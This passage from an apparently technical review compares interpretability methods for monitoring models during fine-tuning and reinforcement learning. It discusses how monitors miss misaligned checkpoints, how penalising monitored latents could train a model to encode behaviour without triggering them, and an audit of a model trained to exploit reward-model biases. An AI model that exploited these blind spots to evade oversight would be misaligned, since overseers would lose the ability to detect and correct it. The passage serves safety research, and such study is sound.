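where F is the number of latents, pᵢ is how strongly to protect latent i, and mᵢ is how much the current task uses it. The first penalty ignores drift up to the limit c. With c = 0.15, as in the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a fully protected latent that drifts by 0.25 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that drifts by 0.35 adds 0.04. The second penalty makes the latents that the task uses change by a minimum amount, since a model could otherwise avoid the first penalty by learning nothing.

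One version of the method stores no earlier data and protects the latents that the current task doesn't use. The other stores activations from 200 examples of each earlier task and limits changes in every latent on those examples. The table gives the average score across all tasks at the end of training. TRACE has eight varied tasks and MedCL has ten biomedical ones. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and O-LoRA gives each task a separate low-rank adapter.

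| Method | TRACE, Gemma | TRACE, Llama | MedCL, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 0.556 | 0.482 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.524 | 0.564 | 0.477 |
| Latent penalty, nothing stored | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.501 |
| Latent penalty, stored activations | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.602 | 0.509 |

The penalty's strongest result is on the biomedical tasks, where the version with stored activations beat every other method by at least 0.10. The penalty also slows training much less than SAE-FD does. A training step took 2.26 seconds with the penalty, compared with 6.54 with SAE-FD and 1.70 without protection. On TRACE, however, O-LoRA did as well or better without a dictionary.

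These scores show that the model kept its skills, but an overseer also needs to know whether the dictionary still describes the model accurately. The version with stored activations doesn't limit how latents change on the new task's text, so new features could form there. The other version measures each latent after the SAE has set small inputs to zero, so a new feature that pushes no latent over its threshold incurs no penalty.

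Online reinforcement learning would add further problems. The method identifies the latents a task uses from its training examples, but in online training the model has not yet written most of those examples. Penalising the latents that an overseer monitors would also favour solutions that encode the same behaviour without activating those latents. Anthropic avoided this risk with Mythos Preview by never training on latent values.

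The method also needs a good dictionary from the start. The public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B explained only about 57% of the variance on the study's data, so the researchers trained their own, which explained about 90%.

### Learning only through existing latents

A stricter approach is to freeze the model and let training act only through the dictionary. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, call this feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). At one layer, a small adapter reads the activation x and decides how much to strengthen or weaken each latent:

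v = sign(Wx + b) · max(0, |Wx + b| − τ)

x′ = x + Dv

D is the decoder of a frozen SAE, and τ holds a learned threshold for each latent. If a latent's threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.8 from the adapter strengthens the latent by 0.3, a score of −0.8 weakens it by 0.3, and a score of 0.3 has no effect. A penalty on the size of the adjustments limits them to an average of 58 to 95 latents per token.

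Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with SimPO on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so despite the method's name, it did not learn from the model's own answers in these tests. They then compared it with models in which SimPO had trained all the weights. In the table, a lower preference loss means the model separates preferred from rejected answers better. The win rate is how often a judge model picked the model's answers over those of a reference model.

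| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.99 | 53.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SimPO | 2.19 | 4.4% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.09 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary SimPO | 2.74 | 77.8% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

FSRL met the training objective about as well as ordinary SimPO did, but it made the models' answers much worse. The larger model could no longer solve any grade-school mathematics problems, although ordinary SimPO had left that ability intact.

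The method's main advantage is that it shows which latents the training relied on. Switching off the adapter's changes to latents for style and formatting raised the smaller model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to latents for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the losses were 3.21 and 2.67. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards polished presentation as a stand-in for quality. That may be true of ordinary training too, but FSRL is weak evidence for it, because training evidently led to a different solution in the 9B model that kept its mathematical ability.

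If a task needs a feature that the dictionary lacks, the adapter can try to build its direction from other latents. A dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so a large enough combination can produce almost any direction, but the latents' labels would then reveal little about the combined effect. With only a few latents, the adapter can only approximate the direction. If the approximation has a cosine of c with the direction needed, every unit of push the right way brings

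√(1/c² − 1)

units of push at right angles to it. When Galichin and colleagues approximated the refusal direction with 64 latents, the best cosine was 0.51, which gives 1.7 units of unwanted push. Side effects of this kind might explain some of the damage to FSRL's answers, though Ferrao and colleagues suspect the lack of a KL penalty. They also acknowledge that a fixed dictionary prevents the method from discovering new concepts.

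*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) adapts the model to the dictionary. The method replaces the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, then trains low-rank adapters to bring the model's predictions back towards the original ones. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the gap in prediction loss that the reconstructions caused.

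The aim was to match the original model rather than learn a new task. A developer could, however, leave the SAE in place during reinforcement learning, so that later layers receive only what the dictionary can represent. This would reduce performance somewhat. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 64.2% with the SAE in place and 65.7% after adaptation. Training could also give an old latent a new meaning, so the developer would still have to check the labels.

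### Following a few named directions

A developer who knows which behaviours to look for may need only a few directions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses seven, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, the researchers gave the original model some system prompts that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along the seven directions. Each check needed 115 activations, whereas the short refit by Kissane and colleagues used 5 million.

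The researchers then used a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate from these seven numbers how often the model would give misaligned answers. They calibrated a separate monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 12 fine-tuning runs per model, and tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from runs on other datasets. The study counts a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, and 217 of the 468 met that definition. The table compares the trait directions with other inputs, using the best prediction method tried for each.

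| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the change in the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Latents of a frozen SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters. In another test, on advice about extreme sports, the researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts. Training on the harmless answers moved one model 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitors still flagged fewer than 1% of safe checkpoints.

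The comparison with the SAE is much less informative, because that SAE had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. Each model also had only 156 calibration checkpoints, fewer than the number of latents, so overfitting is likely. A full-size dictionary with a few well-chosen latents might do much better.

The monitor gave almost no early warning. It usually raised the alarm at the checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold, with an average lead of 0.4 training steps. Its accuracy also depended heavily on calibration. Monitors calibrated on low-rank fine-tuning missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the weights. They failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model. When the calibration data lacked the datasets that most reliably caused misalignment, the monitors missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

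The study leaves reinforcement learning as an open question. Calibrating the monitor for it might take a dozen runs per model, some of which would have to produce a misaligned model, and this could easily cost more than refitting a dictionary. The trait directions also come from the original model, so they can become outdated just as latents can. Above all, the method can't find a concept that nobody has thought to include. Anthropic could measure grader awareness along directions of this kind, but only after discovering it with another method.

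### Describing activations in words

That method was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates an activation into ordinary language without a feature dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built it from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which has only the model's lower layers, predicts the activation from that description.

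The verbaliser and the reconstructor both first learn from Claude-written summaries of text. The verbaliser then learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. The reconstructor learns directly to reduce the difference between the two. In three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

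The best evidence for NLAs comes from an audit of a Claude 3.5 Haiku model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in reward models. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover this motive without seeing the training data. Agents with an SAE found latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA had an advantage because the researchers built it from the misaligned model, whose weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

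The result is also a reason for caution about adaptive feature discovery. The researchers trained the SAE on generic text, apparently with activations from the misaligned model. If so, even a dictionary fitted to the changed model missed the most important concept, because it seldom appeared in the text.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is processing, and further training did not reduce the rate. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur on neighbouring tokens. A good reconstruction score doesn't rule out false claims. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the score compares activations and does not test whether the description is true.

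NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, after the initial training on summaries. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and one step of the example run yields 512,000 tokens. An SAE can process every one of these tokens, but describing them all with an NLA would mean generating 256 million tokens. Even 50 descriptions per answer would take 12.8 million, 25 times as many as the step itself produces.

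### Whether NLAs become outdated

An NLA is trained on the activations of one version of a model, so it can become outdated too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this transfer in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using published NLAs for four models. They applied each NLA to 20 versions of its model, all fine-tuned with low-rank adapters to hint at a secret word without saying it.

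Reconstruction stayed about as good or improved in three of the models. In the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the explained variance fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on neutral prompts and by 24 to 39 points on prompts about the secret word. The fine-tuning had changed activations several times more on these prompts than on neutral ones. An outdated NLA can therefore fail worst on the new behaviour, where an overseer needs it most. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had more than 5.5 trillion tokens of further training.

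Good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful description either. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unchanged verbalisers named the secret word at only 14–27% of token positions in fine-tuned models. That may be enough for an auditor who can read many positions, and the paper notes that training a new verbaliser for each version would take more resources than the audit.

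Refitting an NLA needs little text. The recipe for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with a batch size of 256, so this phase uses at most 128,000 activations. Computation is the bigger obstacle, because each round involves writing descriptions and updating two language models. No study seems to have tested how accurate an NLA remains during a long reinforcement learning run.

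Verbalisers can also describe the difference between two models' activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues asked an agent to identify the fine-tuning behind three misaligned models and graded its answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, compared with 1.80 when it could only question the models. It averaged 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which translates activation differences into tokens and steers the model along those differences. Because the lens requires no training, it may take less compute as a first check than either an NLA or a new dictionary.

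### Comparing what the models write

The simplest alternative is to ignore activations and have a language model compare the two versions' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. A language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives riskier advice", and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

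On three pairs of models, the language model's hypotheses about how the models differed were about as accurate as those from an SAE-based method and applied about as often, but they were more general. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the language model detected more use of tables, while the SAE method detected more vertical bars and hyphens. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

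The result is weaker evidence against dictionaries than it seems, because the SAE analysed only the text the compared models produced. It did this through the activations of a separate model that processed their answers. The experiment therefore compared two ways of analysing text, and a dictionary fitted to the changed model might have found more.

Comparing outputs suits online reinforcement learning well in other respects. The rollouts already contain the new model's answers, so only the old model has to generate more, and there are no labels to go out of date as features change. But rare behaviour remains hard to find. The harmful advice from the Qwen model showed up on only 3.4% of test prompts, and it would take about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 answer in 10,000.

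A model can also change internally without showing it in its answers. The third pair included a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. Neither method discovered this, because the model never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internal activity could plausibly have revealed it.
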